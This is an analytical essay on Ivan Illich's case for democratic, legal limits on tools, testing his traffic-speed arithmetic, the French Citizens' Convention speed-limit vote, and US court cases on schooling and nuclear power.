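# Ivan Illich's political inversion: democratic limits on tools through law and language

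## Why Illich wanted political limits on tools

Ivan Illich was a Catholic priest and social critic who became famous in the 1970s for his attacks on schools, hospitals and other large institutions. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that a society should decide through politics and law how large and powerful its technology may grow, rather than leave the decision to experts.

Illich became a priest in 1950 and first served in a New York parish, where he took the side of the Puerto Rican migrants then arriving in large numbers. From 1961 to 1976 he lived in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where he was the leading figure at the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC), whose seminars attracted critics of development and technology. His opposition to American missions in Latin America made him enemies in the Church. The Holy Office summoned him to Rome in 1968, but he refused to answer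 its questions. After the Vatican moved against CIDOC the next year, he withdrew from Church service, though he never renounced the priesthood. His friend the broadcaster David Cayley writes in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* that Illich crossed the world by jet to argue for limits on speed, and joked about the contradiction. Illich died in Bremen in December 2002.

Illich developed the book through a series of meetings. He and his colleague Valentina Borremans wrote the earliest version in Spanish, as a guideline for two dozen Chilean socialists and other Latin Americans who met at CIDOC. The next version went to a symposium in Cyprus, and the Paris journal *Esprit* printed it in March 1972 with criticisms from eleven writers. Illich and his friend Greer Taylor used a third version at a Canadian law conference in Ottawa in January 1972, where jurists commented on it. Members of a CIDOC seminar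 added more comments that summer, and Illich still called the result a progress report. The Chileans' influence seems clear in the book's long argument about ownership, as does the Canadian lawyers' in its pages on legal procedure.

### Tools and the second watershed

Illich's argument depends on his wide definition of *tool* as any rationally designed device, including drills and syringes but also power stations, factories, school curricula and marriage laws. He left out only things that a given culture does not think of redesigning, such as its basic foods. Cayley, in *Illich as Revolutionary*, suggests that Illich avoided the more usual word, technology, because it sounds like a fate, whereas people can imagine retooling. With so wide a definition, it is not obvious that a hammer and a ministry of education have enough in common to share a theory of limits. Laws also count as tools, so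 people who limit tools by law are using one tool to limit others.

A tool is *convivial*, in Illich's sense, if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. Nobody needs a certificate to use it, nobody has to use it, and one person's use does not interfere with another's. A convivial tool can be technically advanced. Illich gave the example of the telephone, which let anyone with a coin call whomever they chose and say what they liked. Even a hand tool may not be convivial if, like a dentist's drill, it is reserved for one profession by licensing. A convivial society limits its tools so that people can go on using them freely. It may still have schools, fast trains and even television, provided that people do not have to arrange their lives around them. The philosopher Carl Mitcham (1991), in a commentary also called *Tools for Conviviality*,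 concludes that Illich was neither a romantic nor a purist, and the text supports his conclusion.

Medicine was Illich's main example of how a tool goes wrong. He put the first turning point at about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water, soap, aspirin, quinine and insulin did a great deal of good in this period, often without a doctor. In the mid-1950s, medicine passed what Illich called its *second watershed*. Past this point, a tool's further growth harms its original purpose more than it helps. He pointed to drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from prenatal X-rays and the sums hospitals spent on prolonging the lives of the very sick. He also pointed to the mothers, aunts and neighbors who no longer cared for their own sick because professionals had taken over the work.

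The earlier date is easier to verify than the later one. Doctors could measure the earlier change, for instance in infant deaths. For the later one, Illich admitted that no quantitative standard could add up loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering, and he told readers they could accept the pattern without accepting his exact years. The second watershed is therefore a matter of judgment, which people can dispute. Life expectancy in rich countries, for example, went on rising for decades after 1955. (Illich might have replied that he credited most such gains to sanitation, farming and habits of life, and only some of them to doctors.) Because nobody can measure the second watershed directly, it matters a good deal who judges when it has been reached.

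Illich's remedy was *inversion*, which meant turning an institution around so that it serves what people do for themselves instead of increasing its own output. He thought China had done this with medicine. In 1968 the Medical College of Shanghai concluded that it was training doctors for urban minorities while millions of peasants went without. China then gave short courses to lay people, who kept their ordinary jobs and cared for their neighbors when needed, and the college reported a million competent health workers. Illich took the official figures on trust, but wondered whether the medical hierarchy would absorb these "barefoot doctors" as its lowest rank. *Political inversion* is the same reversal across a whole society, in which people use politics and law to limit tools instead of promoting their growth.

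### What the limits protect

Illich wanted limits on tools to protect survival, justice and self-defined work. In his ordering, a society can secure one of these and still lack the next. Limits that keep people alive may leave them without justice, since people can survive in prison. Limits that also distribute industrial products fairly may still leave everyone equally dependent on machinery they have no say over. Self-defined work further requires that no one's chance to express themselves in work depend on forcing someone else to labor, learn or consume.

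Suppose a country generates its electricity cleanly and gives every household the same share. The supply threatens nobody's survival and the distribution is fair, but Illich thought the result could still be intolerable, because powered machines might displace what people used to do with their own energy. Many environmentalists would be content with the clean supply and many socialists with the equal shares, but Illich required both and also cared about what was left for people to do themselves.

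### Why a new owner does not help

Illich argued that some tools do damage whether the owner is a criminal gang, stockholders, the state or a workers' commune. His examples included networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems. Changing the owner, the remedy a socialist reader in 1973 would have suggested, could not stop this damage. A highway that cuts a neighborhood in two does the same harm if a ministry of transport runs it. Illich complained that critics who condemned Ford simply for getting rich from cars encouraged the belief that the same factory could make the public rich.

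He also doubted that new owners would want anything different. Managers run large organizations for output no matter who owns them, and in Illich's account Stalin had turned "control over the means of production" into a race for productivity. Public ownership could even make it harder to refuse what these organizations produce. In a market economy, someone who stays in bed with the flu instead of taking medicine loses only income, but refusing the medicine starts to look like sabotage when the state supplies it free and appeals to the people to meet national goals.

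Illich still wanted public ownership of the means of production, and he wrote that the retooling of society would remain a pious dream unless socialist ideals of justice prevailed. But he thought people should ask whether anyone can control a tool in the public interest before they ask who should own it. For this reason, Mitcham places him among the writers who trace the troubles of industry to the objects themselves, whereas socialists trace them to the social setting. The Soviet example supports Illich by showing that public ownership is not enough to keep a tool within limits. But ownership may still matter, because an owner who profits from each extra mile of road has a reason to build past the second watershed, while a town council may have no such reason.

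### Who sets the limits

Illich assumed that a crisis of industrial society would force limits on growth, but he thought it was still undecided who would set them. A majority afraid of shrinking resources and a growing population might hand its future to technocrats, who would cap growth in every direction just below the point where more production became destructive. Illich called this managerial fascism, and he objected to the level of the caps as much as to the people who would set them. Officials seeking the highest output that people can endure would have a strong incentive to make people endure more. They would turn to more schooling and therapy, and eventually to engineering people to fit the system. Illich wanted instead a political process in which people decide for themselves the most that anyone may claim of a scarce resource.

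A *barrier* is the point beyond which a tool threatens survival. Barriers are the same for every society, and research can help find them. Illich wanted a public kind of research, which he called counterfoil research. A *boundary* is a stricter limit that a community chooses for the life it wants, so two towns that face the same barriers may choose very different boundaries. The technocrats in Illich's bad future would respect only barriers, whereas voters may decide to stop much earlier, perhaps just because they like a quiet street.

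Illich said he was offering a procedure for setting limits, not a utopia, and that each community would use it to choose its own arrangements. He expected temporary agreements on particular limits, which people would keep adjusting as their insights and interests clashed. Later in the book he wanted people to keep the limits "relatively stationary over a long time", which is hard to reconcile with constant adjustment. Perhaps he meant that limits should change slowly but stay open to challenge, though he did not work this out.

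Illich demanded limits on family size along with limits on tools, and he called on everyone to renounce unlimited offspring, affluence and power. He thought the limits on tools would fail unless effective contraception became universal within a decade, but he opposed compelling anyone to use it. He warned that a specialized birth-control program would begin with persuasion and end in forced sterilization. His urgency came from the forecasts of the day, and he believed that feeding the hungry would bring worse starvation by 1985. That did not happen. World population has roughly doubled since 1973, but deaths from famine have fallen far below their mid-century level.

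He was just as blunt about how hard the change would be. Too many people lived on grain and raw materials from far away, and he wrote that the passage to a convivial world would be violently painful for hungry Indians and for helpless New Yorkers. He hoped, for the sake of their survival, that it would not happen all at once. Years later he told Cayley that he had broken down when he began writing the book in 1971, the only time in his life that something like depression had hit him hard. Voters might well reject such a program, but Illich argued that the sacrifices it required could come only from a political process, because no despot could extort them and no social engineer could coax people into them.

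### Three obstacles

Illich named three obstacles to that process: the idolatry of science, the corruption of language, and the loss of respect for the legal and political procedures a society uses to make decisions.

Illich used "idolatry" to mean the habit of treating knowledge as something that institutions manufacture, so that an expert's finding counts as fact and a citizen's own experience as mere opinion. People who think this way leave it to experts to set the upper limits on growth. Illich did not object to research itself. Cayley gives the example of asking whether a nuclear power plant is "safe", which he regards as a matter for common sense and practical judgment. Neighbors cannot work out the odds of a meltdown from everyday experience, so that is only half right. But Illich has a point, because the odds do not determine how much risk they ought to accept.

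Illich objected that speakers had turned their verbs into nouns. Someone who wants to learn says she wants to get an education, and someone who wants to walk says he needs transportation. Both are claiming a share of a product instead of describing something to do. When people express all their wants this way, they can argue about who gets more of the product, but a proposal to limit it sounds like an attack on the want itself. Illich thought his contemporaries found proposals to limit tools obscene, much as their parents had found calls for sexual frankness obscene.

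Parties, legislatures and courts had promoted the growth of industries, schools, hospitals and roads for so long that people had come to regard the law as equipment of the industrial state. Judges sometimes protected an individual against a company, but in Illich's view this merely gave the system an alibi. He understood people's distrust of legal procedure but thought it disastrous, because a community that gives up on its own procedures has no means of holding to a limit it has chosen, and managers will eventually return with promises of better service.

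## How citizens decide where a limit belongs

Illich thought the idolatry of science paralyzed political discussion more than any other obstacle did. He argued that people who leave knowledge to experts first stop trusting their own judgment and then wait to be told what they already know. He also objected on philosophical grounds that a table of measurements contains no decision, just as a book contains no information until a reader interprets it.

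Illich's harshest example was the Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners to find out how long the average person survives torture. The doctors learned what a human body can endure, but nothing about what people will tolerate, which people can only decide for themselves. Illich thought experts who set limits for others were confusing the two. Such experts could find the point at which people complain too loudly and set the standard just below it, which would prevent a revolt but not show that the public had agreed. He also doubted that any closed group of specialists would hold back the growth of its own specialty.

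In a town beside an airport, an acoustic engineer can measure the noise and a doctor can estimate how much sleep residents lose, but neither can settle how much sleep residents should give up so that others can fly cheaply. Researchers can get some measure of what people will tolerate, for instance by comparing the prices of houses under the flight path with those of similar houses elsewhere. But those prices reflect what each buyer accepts, given what the buyer can afford and where the airport already is. The town might choose differently if it could vote on the number of flights.

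Illich wanted a majority to decide where limits belong, using informed judgment and everyday evidence. This works well enough for noise, but not for lead in gasoline or carbon dioxide, which nobody notices until a scientist measures them. Citizens need research before they can judge limits on such pollutants.

### Counterfoil research

Illich wanted counterfoil research to help people detect when a tool is starting to turn destructive, and to design tools that leave everyone as much freedom as possible. He complained that existing research went overwhelmingly into making better products or protecting people so that they could go on consuming. Counterfoil research would instead compare the size of a tool with the size of the group that lives with it. A household, a workplace, a city and a state each have typical distances, populations and energy supplies, and Illich expected trouble when a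 tool far exceeded them.

Illich listed five kinds of damage to look for. A tool can spoil the natural environment. It can create what he called a radical monopoly, in which people can meet a need only through an industrial product. It can subject people to endless teaching and training, concentrate power in a few hands, or change daily life so fast that the past no longer offers guidance. He added a sixth, milder failing called frustration, in which a tool defeats the purpose people use it for.

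Which tools a society rules out depends on which kind of damage it tests for. Illich thought a society could rule out supersonic aircraft to protect the environment, all air travel to keep power from concentrating, and cars to prevent a radical monopoly. If people also wanted to avoid frustration, they might rule out fast public transport. He expected a majority to agree fairly easily on the first five kinds of damage, but he gave no measure of how much concentration of power is too much.

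Counterfoil research would also show people who normally oppose one another that the same trend hurts them all. *Energy and Equity* (1973), Illich's essay on traffic for the newspaper *Le Monde*, describes how ambulances move clinics farther away than anyone can carry a sick child. A landlord and a tenant who fight over the rent would both lose a doctor within walking distance, and a researcher who pointed this out would give them a reason to vote together. But Illich was too hopeful when he wrote that research could connect any group's demand for freedom with the interest of all. In the traffic essay he argued that beyond a certain speed, nobody can save time without making someone else lose it. If he was right, some people gain from fast traffic, and they will learn this from good research.

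### Verbs and nouns

People also need a way to talk about what the researchers find, so Illich wanted to recover ordinary language. The switch from verbs to nouns matters because a neighbor gives nothing up by helping someone who wants to learn, whereas someone who wants "an education" has to compete for a limited number of places. Illich wanted people to argue less about their shares and more about what stops them from acting. If villagers win the right to walk across a walled estate, the landowner loses some privacy, but one person's walk does not use up the next person's.

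Illich drew his evidence from several languages. In Latin America, he reported, only salaried employees said they *had* work, while peasants said they *did* it. He noted that "housing" had come to mean a commodity instead of an activity. He also pointed to Micronesian languages, which have separate ways of saying that an act, a nose, a relative or a canoe is mine, and distinguish a drink I mean to swallow from one I serve to you.

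People speak in different ways about work and ownership, but this does not show that grammar decides which political proposals they can understand. The Latin American employee says he has work because he has a job, which an employer can take away. His way of earning a living probably changed first, and his speech followed. The Micronesian example would support Illich's argument only if speakers of Micronesian languages found it easier to limit their tools, and he did not claim that they do. He also explained the distinction in English, and English readers could understand it.

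Illich wrote that a speed limit, as a major election issue, seemed implausible to the rich and irrelevant to the poor, but the United States adopted a national limit in 1974, the year after his book came out. His comparison with population control also counts against him. He said people had refused for decades to see its urgency, but by 1973 it was a common subject of debate. A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. People who think of transport as something the state owes them may resist a speed limit more than people who think of getting around as something they do. A pollster could test this by describing the same limit in each of these terms.

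### The speed of a bicycle

Illich worked out his ideas most fully for the speed of traffic. In the book he claimed that commuters as a whole lose time once any vehicle in the system goes much faster than a bicycle. Some of the loss is obvious, such as traffic jams, waits for connections and recovery from accidents. People also have to work to pay for faster vehicles and better roads. And fast traffic takes up land and pushes homes, shops and jobs apart, so people need vehicles to cover the added distance. In the traffic essay, he put the critical speed at 15 miles an hour.

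He illustrated the point with a calculation. The typical American man, he said, devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including time spent driving, sitting in traffic, parking, looking for the car afterward, and working to pay for the car, gasoline, tolls, insurance, taxes and tickets. For those hours the man traveled 7,500 miles, which is about 4.7 miles an hour, barely faster than a brisk walk.

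The division is right, but Illich gave no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, and they look too high. If the man averages 25 miles an hour behind the wheel, his 7,500 miles take 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 hours, or more than 32 forty-hour weeks, mostly for earning the money to pay for the car. Few car owners can have spent that much of their pay on one. But Illich did not need the exact figure. If the true total was 800 hours, the man still averaged only 9.4 miles an hour, which a cyclist can match.

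The result depends more on what Illich chose to count. He treated an hour spent earning money for the car like an hour on the road, so a man who gets a raise travels "faster" in the same car. He also ignored passengers. On the same assumptions, one passenger on every trip would raise the average to about 8 miles an hour, even after adding the passenger's own 300 hours. But he also left out the time people spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages because of cars, which would lower the average.

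Illich compared the American with people in countries that have no transport industry. He wrote that they walk wherever they want to go, at about the same speed, and give only 3 to 8 percent of their time to traffic, against 28 percent in the United States. With sixteen waking hours a day, 3 to 8 percent is 175 to 467 hours a year, enough to walk between about 500 and 1,900 miles at three to four miles an hour. The American therefore covers at least roughly four times as much ground, but at about the same speed. The extra distance may be worth the extra time if he uses the car to see more of the country, but not if he needs it to reach a supermarket that has replaced the corner shop.

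None of this yields a threshold of 15 miles an hour. To find one, a researcher would have to compare the total time societies spend on traffic at different top speeds, and Illich admitted that little such research existed. He later credited two colleagues, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Jean Robert, with documenting the argument. Some of his other figures are loose too. In the book, Illich wrote that Jules Verne's traveler Phileas Fogg could have circled the world in forty days at a constant 20 miles an hour, but Fogg would have covered only 19,200 of the roughly 25,000 miles. In the essay Illich used 25 miles an hour, which comes much closer.

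### Experts, voters and 15 miles an hour

Illich nevertheless seems to have made the kind of ruling about the critical speed that he wanted to keep experts from making. He granted that this speed depends on geography, culture, technology and the flow of money, but asserted that it can vary only within a very narrow range.

Illich distinguished barriers from boundaries, and he treated the best speed for traffic as a boundary, which each community chooses for itself. People become frustrated with a tool long before it threatens their survival, and he wrote that only a political procedure could settle how powerful a tool should be. The traffic essay also leaves the final choice to politics. People first have to accept that energy use needs some limit. Reasoning and experiment can then narrow the range in which the critical amount lies. Finally, each community decides how much inequality and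 hurry it will accept in exchange for powerful machines. On this reading, 15 miles an hour is evidence for voters, who remain free to choose another number.

The reply only partly works. Illich's estimate already contains judgments that voters might reject, such as counting paid work as travel time. He also compared growth to heroin and said that the habit distorts people's basic judgments of value. If a town studied his figures and chose 60 miles an hour, he could therefore dismiss its voters as addicts, much as a technocrat might dismiss them as uninformed. To be consistent in letting citizens decide, Illich would have to accept the town's choice even if he disagreed with it, at least after a fair debate.

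### The French Citizens' Convention

France tried something like this in 2019 and 2020, after a fight over a speed limit. In July 2018 the government lowered the limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h to reduce deaths. The Local reported that the change became an early rallying cry of the "yellow vest" protesters, who saw it as an extra tax on people in the countryside. So many speed cameras came under attack that the government at one point estimated 80 percent were out of action. After a year of protests, the government let local authorities bring back the old limit. President Emmanuel Macron also responded to the protesters' demands for more direct democracy by creating a Citizens' Convention for the Climate.

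The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) had 150 members aged 16 to 80, from all backgrounds and occupations. The organizers found them by generating telephone numbers at random, and none had volunteered beforehand. The members had to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. Over nine months they met experts and representatives of business, associations and public bodies. A support group estimated how much their proposals would reduce emissions, and a legal committee turned many of them into draft legislation, but the members voted on the content themselves.

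They proposed lowering the motorway limit from 130 to 110 km/h (81 to 68 mph). They expected this to cut emissions from motorway trips by 20 percent on average, save drivers €1.40 in fuel per 100 km and reduce deaths. They estimated that it would add four to eight minutes to each hour of driving. It would add nearly eleven minutes for a driver who kept to exactly 130 km/h, so they presumably assumed that most people drive more slowly for part of the way.

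Eighty-three members voted for the limit and 56 against (59.7 to 40.3 percent), and ten cast blank ballots. The vote was close by the convention's standards, as 95.9 percent had backed the proposals on trains. Nine members objected that drivers would not obey the limit and that it would do nothing about emissions from electric cars. Eight preferred 120 km/h. The members did not accept every limit proposed to them. The Connexion reported in *French climate convention voters reject 28 hour work week* that 65 percent rejected a plan to reduce working time without loss of pay.

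On June 29, 2020, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. The speed limit was one of the three he turned down, although he spoke only of postponing the debate. *Emmanuel Macron's speech on the Climate and Ecology Convention* (Sortiraparis, 2020) quotes him as saying that reducing the members' work to this one measure would be deeply unfair. He also said that people who drive 45 minutes or an hour to work every day would conclude that the project had no place for them. According to The Connexion (2020), Élisabeth Borne, his minister for transport and ecology, personally favored the limit but first wanted support from the people directly concerned, and pointed out that she did not commute by motorway herself.

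The convention is fairly good evidence that laypeople can take expert advice and still make up their own minds. A petition against the limit, quoted by the motorcycling site Paddock-GP, cited a study by the government's sustainable development commission that estimated the economic effect at about minus €550 million. Such an estimate depends heavily on how analysts value drivers' time. The convention's members drew on a study from the same commission, and a majority still thought the limit was worth the lost time.

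The French also argued furiously about speed limits without first changing how they spoke, which counts against Illich's account of language. Macron said he refused because many people live far from their work and depend on the motorway. Illich's idea of a radical monopoly explains that difficulty better than his argument about nouns.

But the members had a narrower task than Illich would have given them, which was to find ways to meet a target the government had already chosen. They defended the limit as a way to save fuel, lives and emissions, not to bring homes and jobs closer together, and it was more than four times Illich's 15 miles an hour. They could only recommend it, and people who have studied a subject for nine months may no longer think like their neighbors. The gap between the members and the public may have narrowed since. A later budget amendment in the Assemblée nationale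 cited an IFOP poll in which 63 percent of the French favored 110 km/h, and in 2023 the deputy Jacqueline Maquet was still questioning the government about the limit in *Limitation de vitesse à 110 km/h sur les autoroutes*.

### Tools and agents

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies Illich's ideas to AI. O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, and they argue that AI can be convivial when it works as a tool, but not when it acts on its own in ways that reduce people's autonomy. They would therefore favor specialized systems that people use on particular problems over agentic systems that make decisions for them. This preference may not always fit Illich's own test, which was whether anybody can easily use a tool for a purpose of their own. A specialized program that only trained biologists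 can operate might fail, while an agent that fills in forms for a blind man might pass. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend citizens' assemblies, so that experts do not make AI policy alone, but they draw the line between tool and agent themselves rather than leaving it to an assembly. Illich's distinction between barriers and boundaries suggests a way to divide the work. Researchers can estimate whether autonomous systems might escape human control, which would be a barrier, and the public can decide which tasks people should keep for themselves even if the systems are safe.

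## How law makes a limit binding

The members of the French convention voted for a lower motorway speed limit, but the president rejected the proposal and the limit stayed at 130 km/h. A community that has decided where to set a limit still needs a way to make companies and governments respect it. Illich thought people already had one in legal procedure, if they could recover it from its service to industry.

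Illich saw the courts' faults, and even thought that law kept people in the service of machines more effectively than central planning did. He still argued for using it, because he distinguished the content of the law from its *formal structure*, the procedure by which legislatures make laws and courts decide disputes. The content favored growth because people who believed in growth had written it. But people with other aims could use the same procedure to make opposite laws, much as they can use English to sell cars or to complain about them. Illich held that misuse could not wholly corrupt either the procedure or the language.

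Congress used ordinary legislation to fund the interstate highways in 1956, to cap the speed on them at 55 miles an hour in 1974, and to repeal the cap in 1995. Illich was mostly right that constitutions do not stop legislatures from limiting productivity or professional monopolies. The US Supreme Court stopped striking down most economic regulation in the late 1930s. But opponents of a limit can use the same procedure to remove it, so Illich needed something that would make limits last.

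### Precedent

Illich found it in the continuity of the common law, the Anglo-American system in which courts decide like cases alike and each decision guides later ones. In 1910, for example, a wheel of Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and injured him. He had bought the car from a dealer, and manufacturers were normally liable only to the people they sold to. In 1916, New York's highest court let him sue Buick anyway. Courts had long allowed such suits over mislabeled poison, and the judges reasoned that a badly made car was also dangerous to whoever used it. Illich thought judges could build up a law of limits in the same way, by adapting past decisions to present needs.

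Illich also saw that the rapid growth of tools could damage the legal procedure people need to limit them. In a talk from 1971 or 1972, which New Scare City's *Overgrowth* (2013) transcribes, he explained that judges ask how prudent people act in circumstances that usually occur. If tools change fast enough, he argued, hardly any circumstances are usual, and society stops judging people by custom and instead trains them for whatever the engineers have planned next.

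MacPherson's case suggests that judges can extend old rules further than Illich feared, but that they do so slowly. Between his accident and the ruling, the number of cars in the United States grew about fivefold. The ruling made manufacturers liable for bad wheels but did not reduce traffic. In the talk, Illich dismissed this kind of consumer protection because he thought safer cars would only let Americans spend more time traveling.

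### Citizens against corporations

Illich also relied on *adversary procedure*, in which two opposed parties, equal before the law, argue a case before a disinterested tribunal. Each side insists on its own interest, and nobody in the courtroom has to know what is best for society. The ideal judge is an ordinary, prudent person, indifferent to the subject and expert only in the process. This suited Illich's distrust of government by experts. For example, residents suing a nearby airport could call its acoustic engineer as a witness and ask who had decided how much noise was acceptable.

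Illich thought the courts were better suited to disputes with corporations than to quarrels between individuals. Reformers were giving more and more groups the right to sue, and he agreed with critics that the proceedings had become cumbersome and could create new tensions. Neighbors have to go on living next to each other, so mediation often suits them better. A citizen who opposes a corporation may share no continuing interest with it except the point in dispute, and Illich thought such a citizen should fight the case in court. He also wanted plaintiffs, who usually claimed a larger share of what an institution produced, to seek protection from institutions that kept them from doing things for themselves.

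The distinction is hard to maintain. Some of the airport's neighbors probably work there, and they might get fewer night flights sooner by bargaining. One of the cases Illich most admired was also a discrimination suit, the kind that reformers were promoting. Thirteen Black workers at a North Carolina power station had sued Duke Power for requiring a high school diploma for better jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an employer could not use a requirement that kept out Black workers unless it was related to the job. Illich told the story a little loosely, describing one man trying to leave the coal-shoveling department. He hoped the ruling would weaken schools' hold over employment, though he also foresaw that companies would hire sociologists to prove that schooling was job-related.

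### A law against establishing schools

Illich's most definite proposal for a law also concerned schools. In *Deschooling Society*, published two years before *Tools for Conviviality*, he argued that more money could not fix compulsory schooling. The US government had spent over three billion dollars between 1965 and 1968 to help about six million disadvantaged children, and he reported that they had fallen further behind their middle-income classmates. Meanwhile, professionals had discovered another ten million children who needed help. Illich quoted Justice William O. Douglas's remark that the only way to establish an institution is to finance it, and concluded that only taking the money away could stop the damage.

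Illich took the separation of church and state as his model. FEE, a libertarian foundation that admires the proposal, quotes the article he wanted in a bill of rights: "The State shall make no law with respect to the establishment of education." To give it effect, he proposed a second law banning discrimination in hiring, voting or admission to places of learning based on past schooling. Employers could still test whether applicants could do the job. A self-taught bookkeeper could therefore sue a firm that rejected her for lacking a diploma, but not one that rejected her because she could not balance its books.

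The proposal shows how a limit could become a right that one person can enforce in court. But a bill of rights also binds majorities. Read strictly, the article would stop a town from voting for a public school even if nearly everyone wanted one. That is awkward for Illich, who wanted citizens to choose their own limits. He could have replied that Americans already accept this restriction for churches. But most Americans want public schools, while very few want an established church.

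The courts did not go nearly that far. In the talk, Illich mentioned a pending case about the Amish, a Christian community that kept its children out of high school. The Supreme Court ruled for them in May 1972, but on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a merely philosophical objection, like Henry David Thoreau's rejection of the values of his time, would not have been enough, so a parent who objected only because of Illich's arguments would have lost.

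Illich had begun to doubt that a law about schools would achieve what he wanted. He said in the talk that schools were losing their legitimacy anyway, and that teachers might escape the classroom and bother people "like mosquitos" all their lives. By then he wanted society to need less education, which no court can order.

### Lawyers, judges and cost

Illich expected readers to object that not everyone can be a lawyer. He replied that communities could set up their own tribunals and make more use of mediation and arbitration. Agreements on worldwide limits would still need experts, but they would not have to be law school graduates or belong to a closed profession.

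Some jurists put more hope in the legal profession. Harry Arthurs, a Canadian law professor who had commented on Illich's draft, discussed "lawyering and the convivial society" in *Towards a Humane Professionalism* (1972). The paper was written for *Law, Growth and Technology*, a collection published by Illich's center in Cuernavaca. Arthurs later chaired a committee on Canadian legal education, which in its 1983 report tried to cultivate the same "humane professionalism" by reforming law schools and legal research. According to the legal scholar Julian Webb, the report had limited success, partly because of deep problems in legal education and partly because it neglected how law schools teach. This lends some support to Illich's view that it was useless to expect professions to reform themselves.

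It also makes another objection more serious. The people who operate the law share the ideology of growth and write it into the laws they make and apply. Illich granted this and called it folly to expect such people to become guardians of a convivial society. He answered that the objection concerned the law's content, not its formal structure. But the same people operate that structure, and a judge who assumes that more production is always in the public interest is not disinterested in a dispute about production, however carefully she follows the rules. Illich conceded that legislators would have to lose their illusions about growth, and in the meantime he counted on a few exceptional lawyers.

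Miller (2012), in *The Place of Law in Ivan Illich's Vision of Social Transformation*, also worries that disinterested adjudication is losing stature. In this article for a Western New England Law Review symposium on Illich, he finds Illich's idealism alive among lawyers who bring cases to reform the law, but he thinks the decline threatens their work. If people regard judges as politicians, a losing side has little reason to accept a ruling. Gallup found in 2022 that only 25 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court, the lowest figure in about fifty years of polling.

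Miller wonders what Illich would have made of the litigation over the Affordable Care Act, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Illich distrusted compulsory insurance for professional medicine, so he might well have sided with the challengers. He would have had to accept the ruling, though only for the time being. Miller agrees with him that no question of legal doctrine is permanently settled. That gives people who lose a case about a harmful tool reason to hope, but it also worries those who win.

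Illich was least convincing about cost. Critics said that adversary proceedings were already so slow and expensive that few people could use them, and decisions often came too late to matter. He accepted this for disputes between people but said he was concerned with disputes between people and corporations. But a lawsuit against a corporation is usually slower and more expensive than one against a neighbor.

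### The advantage of going to court often

The year after Illich's book, the American law professor Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how a fair procedure can favor one side. He distinguished one-shotters, who go to court rarely, from repeat players, who go often. A person injured in a car accident is typically a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. The company has specialists ready and knows the court staff. It wrote the contract with a possible dispute in mind, and it can accept losing a case now and then if its strategy succeeds over many cases.

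A repeat player can also shape precedent by choosing which cases to settle. Suppose ten families sue a utility over pollution, and its lawyers expect to lose three of the cases. The utility can pay to settle those three and take the other seven to trial. If the lawyers are right, courts will rule for the company in all seven, and later judges will follow those rulings. Even if every judge was fair and every family chose freely, the two features that Illich relied on will have worked together against the next family. The adversary system lets the parties decide which disputes reach judgment, and continuity turns the results into law.

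Galanter thought changing the rules would do little for one-shotters unless they also organized into groups that could act as repeat players. Illich also wanted organized groups, but he said little about who would fund their legal work for twenty years.

Illich admitted that an exceptional lawyer would probably lose such cases, but he thought the lawyer could use the drama of the courtroom to make a point. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, did roughly this when it sued to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. The Supreme Court ruled against the club in 1972 because it had not claimed that the resort would harm its own members. But the suit had delayed construction for years, and the club changed its complaint and continued. In 1978 Congress added the valley to a national park.

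Illich told his audience about a high school girl, aged 16 or 17, who ended up in court after testing and treating 119 schoolmates for syphilis. Doctors testified that she had given every patient a follow-up test, which no public health district in the country had managed. The court dismissed the case on a technicality. Illich took this as a sign that the medical monopoly was breaking, but a dismissal on a technicality sets no precedent on whether an untrained person may treat the sick.

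### Two fights over nuclear power

Mitcham points out that Illich called for lawsuits against technology before the anti-nuclear and environmental movements made them common. But such lawsuits had already begun by 1971, when a citizens' committee in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, lost the next big case. It wanted the commission to consider nuclear waste before licensing the Vermont Yankee plant. The commission dealt with waste in a separate general hearing, where it let opponents make statements but not cross-examine its experts or demand documents. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the resulting rule, saying that the commission had relied on vague assurances from its own head of waste management. The Supreme Court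 reversed the decision without a dissent in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). It held that judges could not make an agency add procedures that Congress had not required, and said that Congress had already chosen to try nuclear power.

The case is a serious problem for Illich. The citizens wanted to question experts before a tribunal, which is close to what he meant by adversary procedure. They lost because the Court left the choice of procedure to the agency. Being a repeat player did not help the council either, as it fought the waste rule again and lost again in the Supreme Court in 1983.

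Two months before that defeat, opponents of nuclear power had won a case over a state law. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Legislators passed the ban partly to head off a stricter ballot measure, which voters then rejected by about two to one. The utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983) the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the federal government, but the justices accepted that California had acted for economic reasons, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close.

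Vermont's legislature later gave itself a veto over running the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant past 2012, and the state senate voted in 2010 to close the plant. The owner sued, and in 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the veto because concern about radiation safety had motivated the legislators. During the debates, one of them had suggested finding another word for safety. Illich complained that people could no longer discuss limits on tools in plain language, and in this case the law gave legislators a reason to avoid plain language. The owner closed the plant in 2014 anyway because it was losing money.

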